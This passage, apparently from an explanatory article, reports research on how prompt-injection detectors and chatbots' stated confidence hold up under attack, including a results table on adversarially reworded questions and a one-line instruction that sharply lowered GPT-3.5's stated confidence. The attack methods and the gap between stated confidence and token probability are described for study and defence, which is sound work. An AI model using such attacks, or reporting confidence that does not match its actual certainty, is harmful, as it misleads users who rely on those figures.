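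Another of his results doesn't depend on the threshold. The detector Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062 on a mixture of 778 harmless documents and 60 attacks, which were documents with hidden scams or misinformation. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907, which means that it gave them an average attack probability of only 0.093. Because attacks were a small share of the mixture, that error could add only about 0.065 to the overall figure, and it would add less than 0.001 if 1 document in 1,000 were an attack. An operator therefore has to measure calibration on attacks separately.

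### Confidence stated in words

A chatbot can also include its confidence in a reply, for example "B, 80%". The probability of the token "B" comes from its logit. The model generates the "80%" as text, like the rest of the reply, so it need not match the probability of "B". Many users see only the stated figure, because the service they use doesn't return token probabilities.

Token probability and written confidence also behave differently under attack. An attacker who keeps lowering the probability of "B" eventually makes another token more probable, but the model can write a low confidence, such as "B, 20%", without changing its answer.

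Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, altered questions from three datasets, one of them medical, to lower the model's stated confidence while roughly preserving each question's meaning. They used 200 questions from each dataset and asked for confidence in four ways. The table gives average results for one type of rewording.

| Model | Questions with lower confidence | Average fall on those questions | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
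|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 32.5% | 13.2 points | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 11.9 points | 25.0% | 58.4% |

The rewording changed at least a quarter of the correct answers, but stated confidence fell by only about 5 to 8 points across all the questions. It fell most on questions where the answer also changed. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

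Confidence changed even less when the attack didn't target it. On an existing set of adversarial film reviews, stated confidence fell by at most 5%, even though such changes effectively reduce accuracy. Obadinma and Zhu also deleted words from questions, starting with the most important. Answers changed more often as more words were deleted, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the words were gone.

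Damaging the question can have little effect on a model's stated confidence, but directly asking for a lower score had a much larger one. In one test, adding "Please provide a low confidence score" to the question lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 94.5% to 32.0%.

Obadinma and Zhu also compared stated confidence with token probabilities and found that the two diverged more after the attacks. A user who can see both could check the answer when they differ widely, but the comparison doesn't show which is more accurate.

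Defences against jailbreak prompts offered little protection. Obadinma and Zhu tried paraphrasing the prompt and making random changes to it before passing it to the model. Both methods often changed the stated confidence on questions that had not been attacked.
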